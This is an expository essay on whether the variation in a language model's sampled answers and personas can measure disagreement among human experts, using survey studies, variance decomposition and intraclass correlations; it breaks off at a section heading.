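# Can the Spread of a Language Model's Answers Stand In for Disagreement Among Human Experts?

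## Model answers and expert opinions: what varies in each

A large language model generates text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Its answer to a question can change from one run to the next, and can change further if the user rewords the question or tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Since 2022, social scientists have used this variation to simulate respondents to opinion surveys. More recently, risk analysts have tried using it to simulate expert panels, which are groups of specialists who each answer the same questions.

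Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The average was 2.76. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 1.32, which is wide for a five-point scale. Suppose a researcher now puts the statement to 30 such experts once each, and to one model 30 times. Each set of 30 answers would have an average and a spread, and the two spreads could match to two decimal places. But the experts' answers would come from 30 people who had each read and worked separately, while the model's would all come from one program reading one prompt. Whether the two sets have more in common than their format depends on what made the answers differ within each.

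### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a text (the prompt), it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary would be to come next if the text were an excerpt from something already written. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" gets a high probability after "Can you come" and "bananas" a low one, while after "Can you eat" the order reverses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, then the model computes new probabilities for the next token, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The result is a sampled answer, one of many that the model's probabilities allow.

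In an invented example, a model that must reply to the off-switch statement with a single digit assigns probabilities of 10% to 1, 45% to 2, 30% to 3 and 15% to 4. Thirty runs will then give roughly three 1s, thirteen or fourteen 2s, nine 3s and four or five 4s. Anyone who saw only the tally would take it for a divided panel that leans towards disagreeing. But the four percentages were set before the first run, and another 300 runs would only measure them more precisely, without adding a respondent. When a model writes out its reasons before the number, the random draws also affect the reasons, since one different word near the start can lead to a different argument and a different digit. The 30 answers then come with 30 plausible rationales and look even more like a panel's, although the variation still comes from random draws.

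Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make a related point with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot generates each yes or no to fit the earlier ones without having picked an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. They point out that a hidden note recording the object would prevent this. Without a similar record of its position, an answer of 2 on one run doesn't show that the model held that position before the question, or that it will start from there next time.

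There is still reason to expect some resemblance to human opinion because of how models are trained. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, learned from writers who disagree with one another, and it predicts their disagreements well only by giving each side some probability. Argyle and colleagues build on this by assuming that a model's output comes from a combination of many distributions, belonging to different groups of people, and that a suitable prompt can select one of them. On that view, a base model's sampled answers partly reflect real disagreement. However, the weight given to each side would depend on how much it has written, which is a poor guide to how much it knows.

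Most people use models that have also gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can imitate, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are right, 30 runs of a commercial assistant are 30 replies from one character, and the odds of a 2 rather than a 3 depend partly on what its developers rewarded.

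One way researchers can get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. Near zero, the software takes the most probable token practically every time, even when the odds are 51 to 49. At 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, fill in survey respondents' race from their other answers. At a temperature of 0.001, it filled in "white" for every respondent. At 0.7, their usual setting, it did so for 97%, compared with 80% who were white among the human respondents. Raising the temperature to 1.0 made more replies unusable, and the number of complete cases fell from 1,782 to 1,022.

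The other control is the persona, a description in the prompt of the person the model should answer as. (Marks and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any character a model can imitate.) A persona changes the model's input, so it can shift the probabilities in a particular direction, such as towards the views of a malware analyst, whereas temperature only makes unlikely answers more or less frequent.

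### What an expert survey collects

An expert survey normally records one answer per person to each question. The spread in those answers comes from differences between people and from variation in how each person would answer on different days, which can't be measured by asking only once. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, sort the causes of expert disagreement into two kinds. The first kind lies with the experts: incompetence, the limits of human judgment, personal beliefs and interests, and the methods their field favours. The second is the complexity and uncertainty of the world, which can make disagreement a normal part of research. A single dispute can have several causes.

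In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the off-switch statement, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. The safety group was only about a tenth of the sample, and most of it came through one fellowship programme, so 1.29 should not be taken as the profession's view. The gap does accompany other differences among the experts. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation, which bears directly on whether an off switch would work. Experts who thought that people can always turn AIs off also tended to expect AIs to remain tools without goals of their own, and to find catastrophic risks overstated, so one answer from an expert helps predict another. Separate runs of a model on separate questions lack this connection unless the researcher supplies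 it by keeping the same persona or the same conversation throughout.

Some of the spread among human experts is also poor evidence of real disagreement. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* describes a panel on two flame retardants whose members criticised the procedure. They thought that differences in how they read the questions, including misreadings, could have influenced the responses, and they wanted an "I don't know" option. They also had different ideas of what counts as a policy action, so two of them could agree on the chemistry and still give different answers. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, adds that some experts may be systematically optimistic or pessimistic. It also argues that large differences may reflect separate schools of thought, which an analyst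 does better to examine one by one than to average. A panel's standard deviation combines all of these sources, so a model that matched it exactly might have reproduced the schools of thought or only the amount of confusion.

### From simulated voters to simulated experts

Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling" for using a model as a virtual population of respondents, in a paper circulated in September 2022 and published in a journal in 2023. They took real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned each one's race, age, party, ideology and other details into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They drew the backstories from a nationally representative survey to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample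 of the electorate. GPT-3's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, against a share of 0.404 among the human respondents. For Donald Trump in 2020, the figures were 0.472 and 0.412. The simulated vote matched the person's reported vote in 85 to 89% of cases, but in only 53% for pure independents in 2020, little better than chance. The researchers did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual.

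In the vote study, the researchers used the probability GPT-3 gave each candidate, with no random draw. For the person-by-person comparison, they counted a Republican probability above one half as a Republican vote. Any difference between two silicon voters therefore came from their backstories, which thousands of real people had supplied.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how falling response rates and rising costs in ordinary surveys made it attractive to simulate respondents with language models. It also lists faults that other researchers soon found, including simulated answers that vary less than human ones. Results since then have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which some outcomes matched and others showed distorted groups. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large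 language models* (2025) compared 252 configurations of a silicon sample and found that defensible choices, such as which model or prompt format to use, could change conclusions about how well the sample matched human data. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that even with GPT 5.4, a newer model, silicon samples still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

The case for a substitute is stronger for experts than for voters, because experts are scarcer and cost more. The usual formal way to collect their judgments is the Delphi method, in which specialists give estimates and reasons separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. One risk assessment of five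 US nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took multiple years. Argyle and colleagues' first study, by contrast, cost $29 in model fees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests that simulated experts could replace or supplement human ones, because human experts are expensive, scarce and tend not to know both AI development and the field at risk.

No election study supplies thousands of expert backstories, so someone has to write the personas for a simulated expert panel. For their cybersecurity questions, Lorenz and Fritz adapted five from an earlier study: a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Ku and colleagues' work on a Taiwanese election survey suggests that such short descriptions may be weak predictors of a person's opinions. A statistical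 model that had only five demographic facts about each respondent predicted 47.0% of answers correctly, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. A model that also had 28 of the respondent's other answers reached 58.3%. Those respondents were ordinary citizens, and Field's averages suggest that occupation is more informative about AI experts' views. But Field also found linked beliefs and unequal familiarity with key concepts, and a job title doesn't specify most of that. Lorenz and Fritz report that the spread within their simulated panels indicates where disagreement is largest but not how large it is.

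### Opinion fuzzing

Ozzie Gooen's proposal, *Opinion fuzzing*, addresses a different worry, that a single model answer is too unstable to rely on. Gooen suggests asking the same question across several models, many wordings and a few personas, then studying the pattern of the answers as well as their average. In the worked example, the question is whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Twenty wordings, five models and four personas (among them an energy policy analyst and a climate technology investor) make 400 queries, which would cost between 11 cents and $3.80, depending on the model, at the prices Gooen lists. The hypothetical results have a median of 62%, a range of 35 to 85%, and a rise of about 12 percentage points when the question is whether the target "is achievable".

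In a late 2024 competition for AI forecasters run by the platform Metaculus, 76% of prize winners called a model repeatedly and took the median or mean of its forecasts. This is evidence that averaging improves forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the spread around the average resembles disagreement among experts. Gooen does not claim that it does, concedes that simulated personas may fail to capture real expert disagreements, and would want to test them empirically before making them a core part of the method. Different models also share training data and so tend to make the same mistakes, so their answers can agree closely and still be wrong.

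In the solar example, some of the hypothetical range of 35 to 85% would come from the phrase "is achievable", and some from chance, since the design asks each combination of model, wording and persona only once. If an analyst reported that "simulated experts put the chance between 35 and 85%", readers would picture one specialist defending 35% and another defending 85%, although there may be no expert who holds either view. An analyst could just as easily report a consensus among experts without having consulted any, because a post-trained assistant at a low temperature might return 62% thirty times in a row.

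## Choosing what the spread is meant to measure

A reader told that simulated experts put the chance of meeting the solar target "between 35 and 85%" could interpret the range in four ways. It could be how far apart specialists' best estimates are, how unsure each specialist is, how unsure the model is about the target, or the model's forecast of what specialists would say if asked. These can differ widely on the same question, so researchers who compare a model's spread with a panel's have to specify which one they want to measure.

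Economists distinguish disagreement among forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Some surveys ask each professional forecaster for a full set of probabilities, such as a 20% chance that inflation will be between 2 and 2.5%. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) applies a formula from Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) to such data. If an analyst averages all the forecasters' distributions into one, the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the result equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If two forecasters expect inflation of 2% and 4%, each with a standard deviation of half a point, the pooled variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Two forecasters who agree on 3%, each with a standard deviation of about 1.12 points, also produce a pooled variance of 1.25.

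Disagreement and uncertainty can still move together. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) reruns an earlier analysis of inflation forecasts and finds that measured uncertainty rose when forecasters disagreed more (a coefficient of 0.49, with a standard error of 0.21), while the level of inflation they expected made no clear difference. Disagreement may therefore be a usable sign of uncertainty in that survey, but it would be a poor one where experts share the same doubts.

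A model's own uncertainty is easy to confuse with its forecast of other people's answers, because researchers get both from the same probabilities. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, describe two ways that people who build language software interpret these numbers. Some treat a probability of 70% as the model's confidence that an answer is correct, and others treat it as the share of people who would give that answer. When a model gives two answers equal probability, the first group concludes that the model's prediction is unreliable, while the second concludes that people are divided.

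A forecast of how people will answer a question can differ widely from an estimate of what is true. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use the example of a survey of American adults in which about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were not sure. A model that forecasts survey answers should reproduce those shares, but one that estimates the probability that the Earth is flat should put it near zero, whatever the survey found.

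### Two panels with the same split

Suppose every expert in panel A gives a claim a 50% probability, while in panel B half the experts give it 95% and half give it 5%. An interviewer accepts only "yes" or "no", and each expert says yes with the probability they give the claim. Both panels will split about 50/50, although the experts in panel A all agree and those in panel B form two confident, opposing camps.

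To see where the variation comes from, count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. An expert with credence *p* then gives answers with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of the whole panel into a part within experts and a part between them:

total variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

In panel A, the part within experts is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the part between experts is zero because everyone has the same *p*. In panel B, the part within experts is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for both camps. Each camp's credence is 0.45 away from the panel's average of 0.5, so the part between experts is 0.45² = 0.2025. The total is again 0.25.

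| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 50% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Within experts (repeat noise) | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Between experts (stable differences) | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Chance that one expert's two answers agree | 50% | 90.5% |

We can tell the panels apart by asking each expert the question twice, but not by collecting single answers from more experts. An expert gives the same answer twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 50% for everyone in panel A and 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 90.5% for everyone in panel B. This assumes that experts answer afresh the second time instead of recalling their first answer.

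Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use the same reasoning to find gaps in a model's knowledge. A model may predict heads with 50% probability because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't tell which of two oppositely biased coins is being tossed. Showing it the result of one toss improves its prediction of the next only in the second case. Their measure multiplies the probability of an answer by how much that probability rises after the model is shown the same answer once. For panel B, with experts in place of coins, it gives 0.5 × (0.905 − 0.5) = 0.2025, which is the part between experts. Both answers have to come from the same expert, because two members picked at random from a large panel B agree only 50% of the time, as they would in panel A.

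Real experts may not answer in proportion to their credence. Someone who is 95% sure the answer is yes and wants to be right will say yes every time. If panel B's experts answer this way, the panel has no repeat noise and all its variance is between experts. Asking for credences directly avoids the problem, because panel A would then give all 50s and panel B a mixture of 95s and 5s.

A 15 to 15 split across thirty separate runs of a model is compatible with either panel. Running the prompt again gives a second answer, but not from the same respondent, because nothing carries over from one run to the next. Sampled answers could contain differences between experts only if something in each run represented a particular expert.

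### Why sampling might draw on many experts

The best argument that something does play this part extends Argyle and colleagues' assumption that a model's output combines the views of many groups. Each document in the training text mostly reflects the views of whoever wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small version of this situation by training a small language model on 10,000 encyclopedia articles, each with ten statements by a single author. There were three equally common types of author, which were not labelled in the training text. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions.

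Of the model's articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the one third each in the training data. If the model had blended its authors, its articles would have mixed the two sets of beliefs indiscriminately. By the fifth statement, the model's internal state predicted the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for A-type articles, the model produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

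The general form of the argument is simple to write down. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider *k* experts who each answer with their own probabilities, and a model that imitates the pooled answers perfectly. The model's probability for an answer *y* to a question *x* is

(1/*k*) × [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)]

where *f*ᵢ stands for the probabilities of expert *i*. This is a mixture, and sampling from it amounts to picking an expert at random and then picking one of that expert's answers. A model trained on text from panel B would say yes half the time. If the text then showed the same author facing the question again, the model should repeat the answer 90.5% of the time, as a member of panel B would.

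Context could then narrow the mixture to the right people. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which someone watches a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber. When the observer was a physicist, the model continued with a prediction that both would fall at the same rate. When the observer had never seen the demonstration, the model continued with a prediction that the bowling ball would land first, and added that this was wrong. On the most hopeful view, a prompt that looks like the start of a specialist's report would shift the probabilities towards specialists, and repeated sampling would be a poll of those who might have written it.

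*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) supports the premise, describing training on text as learning the overall distribution of what a society writes. But the sampling has to preserve that distribution. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the temperature turns a mixture into something like a majority vote. Their chess model, trained only on players rated up to 1,000, played at about 1,500 when the temperature was 0.001. The vote removed individual players' mistakes, and it would also remove minority opinions from an expert panel.

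### What stands between a mixture and a panel

Zhang and colleagues assume that every expert is equally likely to have supplied an answer, but experts who write more contribute more of the real training text. Suppose the confident believers in panel B have written nine times as much as the confident sceptics. A perfect imitator would then say yes 86% of the time, and the between-expert variance would fall from 0.2025 to 0.0729, although no expert has changed their mind. People also write about what they find worth saying. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom bother to say that a banana is yellow. Similarly, a claim that all specialists accept may appear in print mainly where somebody disputes it.

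A prompt that looks like a specialist's report would partly help by giving amateurs less weight, but specialists who write a lot would still outweigh those who write little. Text in one voice also implies one author, and in Andreas's encyclopedia, each further statement narrows down who that could be. If a prompt reveals its author's camp in panel B, the variance of the sampled answers drops from 0.25 to 0.0475, leaving only one expert's uncertainty. A long, detailed persona can therefore remove the disagreement the researcher wanted to measure. With a vague persona, the training text determines which authors are likely.

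*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that capable models are unlikely to simulate only the author of a text, because predicting text well also requires a picture of the people and events around that author. If so, a prompt could be written as the record of a whole panel and draw on several experts at once. But this would ask the model to forecast the panel instead of sampling one respondent at a time.

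Post-training weakens the argument further. Developers reward a model for individual replies, and Wagner and Abend point out that the highest reward comes from giving the best reply every time. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone predicting each toss does best by always saying heads, so their answers have no spread even though the coin's results do. On this account, some of the narrowing that researchers find in post-trained models results from training them to maximize reward.

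Wagner and Abend think the wording of a question can have a similar effect even without post-training. When a base model continues "The keys to the cabinet", its probabilities for "is" and "are" should match how often writers use each. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the right answer is "are" on every run. Most prompts for simulated experts ask questions this way.

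There is also direct evidence that post-training makes a model worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared models trained on human feedback with the base models they came from, and found that the base models predicted text better in several domains. Further training on text did not close the gap. So even if the mixture argument holds for a base model, we can't assume it holds for a commercial assistant.

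### An early test on single words

An experiment on older models gives some idea of how well a base model reproduced human variation before any of these complications. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used 2,687 text openings, each with next-word suggestions from about 40 people. They drew at least 40 words from each model per opening and compared each word's share of the model's answers with its share of the people's answers. They measured the distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, so 0 means identical shares and 1 means no word in common.

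Two halves of the same human group lay 0.42 apart on average, since about 20 people are too few to estimate the share giving each answer precisely. GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, lay 0.64 from the human answers, and the much larger BLOOM, from 2022, lay 0.61 from them. The distance for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was 0.76, rising to 0.82 when Ilia and Aziz asked it for a list of 40 options in one go. Training GPT-2 further on similar passages did not help. Ilia and Aziz would have had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's sets of probabilities with human ones to reduce its distance to that between the two human halves. The match was worst for openings that allowed many continuations, where people varied most.

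Ilia and Aziz suspect that the models fell short because most openings occur only once in the training text, so models are rarely trained on several people's continuations of the same opening. The same is probably true of most questions someone might ask an expert panel.

They also computed a standard calibration score, which checks whether a model's most probable word is right as often as its probability implies. GPT-2's error was 0.02, against 0.14 for the human answers. GPT-2 therefore looked better calibrated than people, even though its words poorly matched the range that people produced. These models are now several generations old, and guessing a word is very different from judging a risk. Later projects such as *Learning to vary* (2025) tried to teach models this kind of variation. Still, the two scores show that good calibration is not evidence that a model can predict the spread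 of human answers.

### Averages and mixtures

According to a rival account, a model learns from many people, so its answers should vary less than theirs. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024) had models rate the plausibility of sentences from 1 to 7, a task for which language researchers normally recruit people. They collected 20 ratings per sentence. When the prompt included examples like the sentences to be rated, GPT-4's average ratings correlated closely with the human averages (0.78 to 0.92 across four sets of sentences). But the standard deviations of GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's ratings were far below the human ones, even at a temperature of 1.5, which should have made the answers more varied.

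Amouyal and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that each model answer is in effect an average over *N* people. If individual ratings have a variance of σ², the average of *N* independent ratings has a variance of σ²/*N*. Dividing the human variance by the model's would then give *N*. With a human standard deviation of 1.5 and a model standard deviation of 0.3 (invented figures), *N* would be 25.

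But training on many authors produces a mixture of their answers, which keeps the full variance. Suppose half of all raters give a sentence a 2 and the other half give it a 6. The mean is 4 and the variance is 4. A model that has learned this perfectly gives "2" and "6" a probability of 50% each. Its sampled answers have a variance of 4 whether it learned from 16 raters or 16 million, and it never answers 4. If each answer were instead the average of 16 raters, the variance would be 4/16 = 0.25 and most answers would lie within a point of 4, a rating that nobody gave. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the imitator averages the experts' probabilities, not their answers.

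The ratio of variances, *N*, is also not a count of people. Lowering the temperature towards zero shrinks the model's variance towards zero, so *N* grows without limit even though the training text is the same. Both models had been post-trained, and the prompts that produced the reported spreads included 21 rated examples with reasons, which may have set a common standard for what deserves a 3 or a 5. Either seems a more likely cause of the narrow spread than averaging over authors. A post-trained model might still reach a middling answer by weighing both sides, which would look like an average. Comparing the shapes of the experts' and the model's answers, as well as their widths, would show whether the model's answers do fall in the middle. If the experts fall into two camps and the model's answers cluster between them, multiplying the model's spread by some factor will not recover the camps.

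### A spread that would mean uncertainty about the truth

Some AI researchers want a system whose varied outputs would not represent people at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research plan by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes what it calls a Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would answer questions by averaging over what those theories predict. The system would sample each theory in proportion to its posterior probability, meaning its probability once the data are in:

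probability of a theory given the data ∝ probability of the data given the theory × prior probability of the theory

A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length. If it halves with every extra bit, and two theories explain the data equally well, the one that takes ten more bits to state is about a thousand times less probable.

Suppose two theories are equally simple and explain the data equally well, but 90% of specialists hold one of them. Sampling specialists would give a split of 90 to 10, while sampling theories would give 50 to 50. A decisive experiment could move the split between theories to 99 to 1 before any specialist had published a change of mind. Bengio and colleagues want the spread across theories because it keeps a system from relying entirely on one explanation when another, equally good one predicts harm.

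If one theory gives a claim a probability of 95% and the other gives it 5%, the variance between theories is 0.2025, the same as in panel B, even though no experts are involved. An analyst who reports a between-group variance therefore has to say what the groups are.

A later version separates what sources say from whether it is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose rewriting most training text as records that a named source made a statement at a certain time. The system would treat the truth of the statement as a separate, hidden variable and estimate it. A Flat Earth Society page would count as evidence about what the society says, and the system could still give a flat Earth a negligible probability. Expert opinion would still count as evidence, and the system could give more weight to sources that have proved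 reliable, but it would not decide what is true by counting how many experts hold each view.

With such a system, a user could ask how likely a claim is to be true and, separately, how likely a given specialist is to assert it. A language model's sampled answers combine the two. The system is so far only a design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out what the rewriting step must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it.

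## Separating repeat noise from differences between respondents

Asking each expert twice would tell panels A and B apart, but two runs of a bare prompt don't come from the same respondent. A researcher can create a respondent by writing a persona and keeping it fixed across runs. If the malware analyst persona answers ten times, the variation among its answers is repeat noise. A gap between the malware analyst and the compliance officer that persists however many times both answer is a stable difference.

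### Designing the runs and the second round

The researcher first chooses the respondents, usually personas but possibly different models, and then writes several wordings of the question that mean the same thing. Every respondent answers every wording several times, so ten personas, five wordings and four repeats take 200 calls. Each call should start a new conversation, since a model may copy earlier answers that are still in its prompt.

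Every persona should get every wording. If only the technology investor in Gooen's solar example had received the phrase "is achievable", the effect of the phrase would have looked like an investor's optimism. Asking each persona each wording more than once is just as necessary. With one answer per combination, as in Gooen's design, an odd answer could be due to chance or to that persona's reaction to that wording.

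At least some of the experts need to answer the same question a second time, without seeing their first answers. Half the squared difference between an expert's two answers, averaged across experts, estimates the retest noise. If news between the two rounds moved everyone in the same direction, the analyst should subtract the average shift from each difference before squaring it.

Many expert surveys already have two rounds, but usually with a discussion or a summary of the group's answers in between. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts judged the disease risks of releasing sihek, a kingfisher, and discussed their answers between rounds. Disagreement among them rose for nine of 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. An analyst who treated those rounds as a retest would count changes of mind caused by the discussion as noise.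 The later rounds of a Delphi study have the same problem.

### Estimating the two parts

With a single wording, each answer is the sum of three terms:

answer = overall mean + respondent's stable difference + repeat noise

Let *S* be the variance of the stable differences and *E* the variance of the repeat noise. If the two are independent, the total variance is *S* + *E*. The intraclass correlation is the stable share of that total:

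intraclass correlation = *S* / (*S* + *E*)

It is 0 if the respondents are interchangeable and 1 if each of them always gives the same answer.

The estimates come from two quantities that statisticians call mean squares. For the within-respondent mean square, the analyst computes the variance of each respondent's *n* answers and averages these variances. This estimates *E*. For the between-respondent mean square, the analyst computes the variance of the respondents' averages and multiplies it by *n*. An average of *n* answers still contains some noise, with a variance of *E*/*n*, so the averages have a variance of *S* + *E*/*n*, and the between-respondent mean square estimates *nS* + *E*. Subtracting one mean square from the other gives

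*S* = (between − within) / *n*

intraclass correlation = (between − within) / (between + (*n* − 1) × within)

### A worked example

In an invented example, experts answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100. Their answers have a variance of 400, and asking them again gives an estimated retest noise variance of 100. Models X and Y each answer the question as 10 personas, 10 times per persona.

| | Experts | Model X | Model Y |
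|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 400 | 404 | 300 |
| Repeat noise | 100 | 400 | 60 |
| Stable differences | 300 | 4 | 240 |
| Standard deviation, all variation | 20.0 | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| Standard deviation, stable differences only | 17.3 | 2.0 | 15.5 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Model Y reproduces the experts' disagreement better than model X, but a researcher who ran each persona once would probably choose X. With one run per persona, the disagreement ratio, which is the standard deviation of the simulated panel divided by that of the human panel, is 1.00 for X and 0.87 for Y. The ratio for stable differences alone is 0.12 for X and 0.89 for Y. X's personas hold practically the same position, and nearly all of their apparent disagreement would change on the next run. Y's personas differ from one another almost as much as the experts do.

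Averaging each persona's ten answers before measuring the spread removes only part of the error. X's averages would have a variance of 4 + 400/10 = 44, or a standard deviation of 6.6, more than three times the true standard deviation of 2. Using the mean squares corrects for this. For X, they would average 440 between personas and 400 within them, so *S* = (440 − 400)/10 = 4. For Y, they would average 2,460 and 60, so *S* = 240.

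A single experiment of this size can tell X from Y but cannot measure X precisely. If the answers are normally distributed and the mean squares equal those averages, the 95% interval for the intraclass correlation runs from 0 to about 0.22 for X and from about 0.63 to 0.93 for Y. In nearly half of such experiments on X, the between-persona mean square would be smaller than the within-persona mean square, so the estimate of *S* would be negative. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero.

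Differences between personas may be stable and as large as those between experts, yet still not match how experts disagree. Y's ten positions might be ones that no expert holds, and a persona can repeat an answer without having reasons for it. Detecting either problem requires other tests.

### Intraclass correlations in real models

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to eight language models. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation, politics and hobbies, and had every model introduce itself three times as each persona, at a temperature of 0.9. They measured seven features of the writing, including length, variety of vocabulary, hedging and emotional words, and averaged the intraclass correlations.

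The averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.51. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest average. 83% of its variation was noise, and two introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas. The four models trained for role-play had the lowest averages, from 0.17 to 0.28, while the general-purpose models ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. So a model trained for role-play is not necessarily a better source of distinct respondents. However, these figures describe style, not opinions, and most of the models were small, open-weight models. There were also no human introductions for comparison.

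The most consistent model, Qwen3-4B, was also the most formulaic. Only 57% of its opening sentences that Xiao and colleagues checked were unique, the lowest share of any model, and 13.6% followed one template. The intraclass correlation is a ratio, so it can be high even when both parts are small. If each persona always repeats the same answer, and the answers range from 49 to 51 across personas, the correlation is 1 even though the panel hardly disagrees. Researchers should therefore report *S* alongside the ratio.

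Stable differences between personas can also be too large. Xiao and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to personas described as high in a trait and to others described as low in it. Psychologists call a gap of two standard deviations huge, but the two groups' average scores were more than six standard deviations apart in every model that followed the descriptions closely, and 13.7 apart in Qwen3-32B.

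The intraclass correlation also helps a researcher decide how many repeats to run. When *n* answers per persona are averaged, the stable share of the variance is *S*/(*S* + *E*/*n*). Raising that share to three quarters takes three repeats per persona for a model with a correlation of 0.51, 15 for one with 0.17, and 300 for Model X.

### Adding several wordings

When *p* personas each answer *w* wordings *n* times, the variance has four parts. *S* and *E* are as before, except that *S* now counts only differences that hold up across wordings. *W* is the variance from wordings that move every persona alike, as "is achievable" might. *I*, the interaction, is the variance from wordings that move some personas more than others. Each part comes from comparing mean squares:

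| Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Between personas | *E* + *nI* + *wnS* |
| Between wordings | *E* + *nI* + *pnW* |
| Persona-by-wording interaction | *E* + *nI* |
| Between repeats | *E* |

*S* is the difference between the persona mean square and the interaction mean square, divided by *wn*. With only one wording, *I* cannot be separated from *S*, so a persona's reaction to the phrasing is counted as an opinion.

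*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how large this error can be. The study concerns bias in complaint handling and has no simulated experts, but a simulated panel needs the same design. Priest took 1,000 consumer complaints about US financial companies and had two language models each rewrite every complaint in 36 styles, combining age, location, education and social status, with instructions to keep the facts. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then estimated how likely each version was to merit no action, a non-monetary remedy or money, with these options presented in all six possible orders. The personas describe the complainants, and Jev is the only judge.

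Leaving out differences between complaints, the variance in the probability of a monetary remedy divided as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that both rewriting models reproduced | 1.6% |
| Other identifiable persona effects | 0.06% |
| Which model did the rewriting | 47% |
| Combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Order of the options, and noise in Jev | 12% |

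With a single rewriting model, the 39% would have been counted together with the 1.6% for persona, and persona effects would have looked about 25 times as large. Priest also compared Jev's probabilities for pairs of texts, using the same distance measure that Ilia and Aziz used to compare next-word suggestions. Scoring the same text twice gave an average distance of 0.021, and reversing the options gave 0.058. Two rewrites of a complaint by different models were 0.091 apart when the persona was the same and 0.092 apart when it was different, so almost all of the apparent persona effect came from writing the text a second time.

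Priest fitted this variance model after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory. The 39% may also include real persona effects that only one of the rewriting models brought out, because each model rewrote a complaint only once per persona. Two or more rewrites per persona by each model would have separated these effects from ordinary paraphrasing. The equivalent for a simulated panel is to word each expert's description in several ways, because another description of the same malware analyst might get a different answer.

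### How much people contradict themselves

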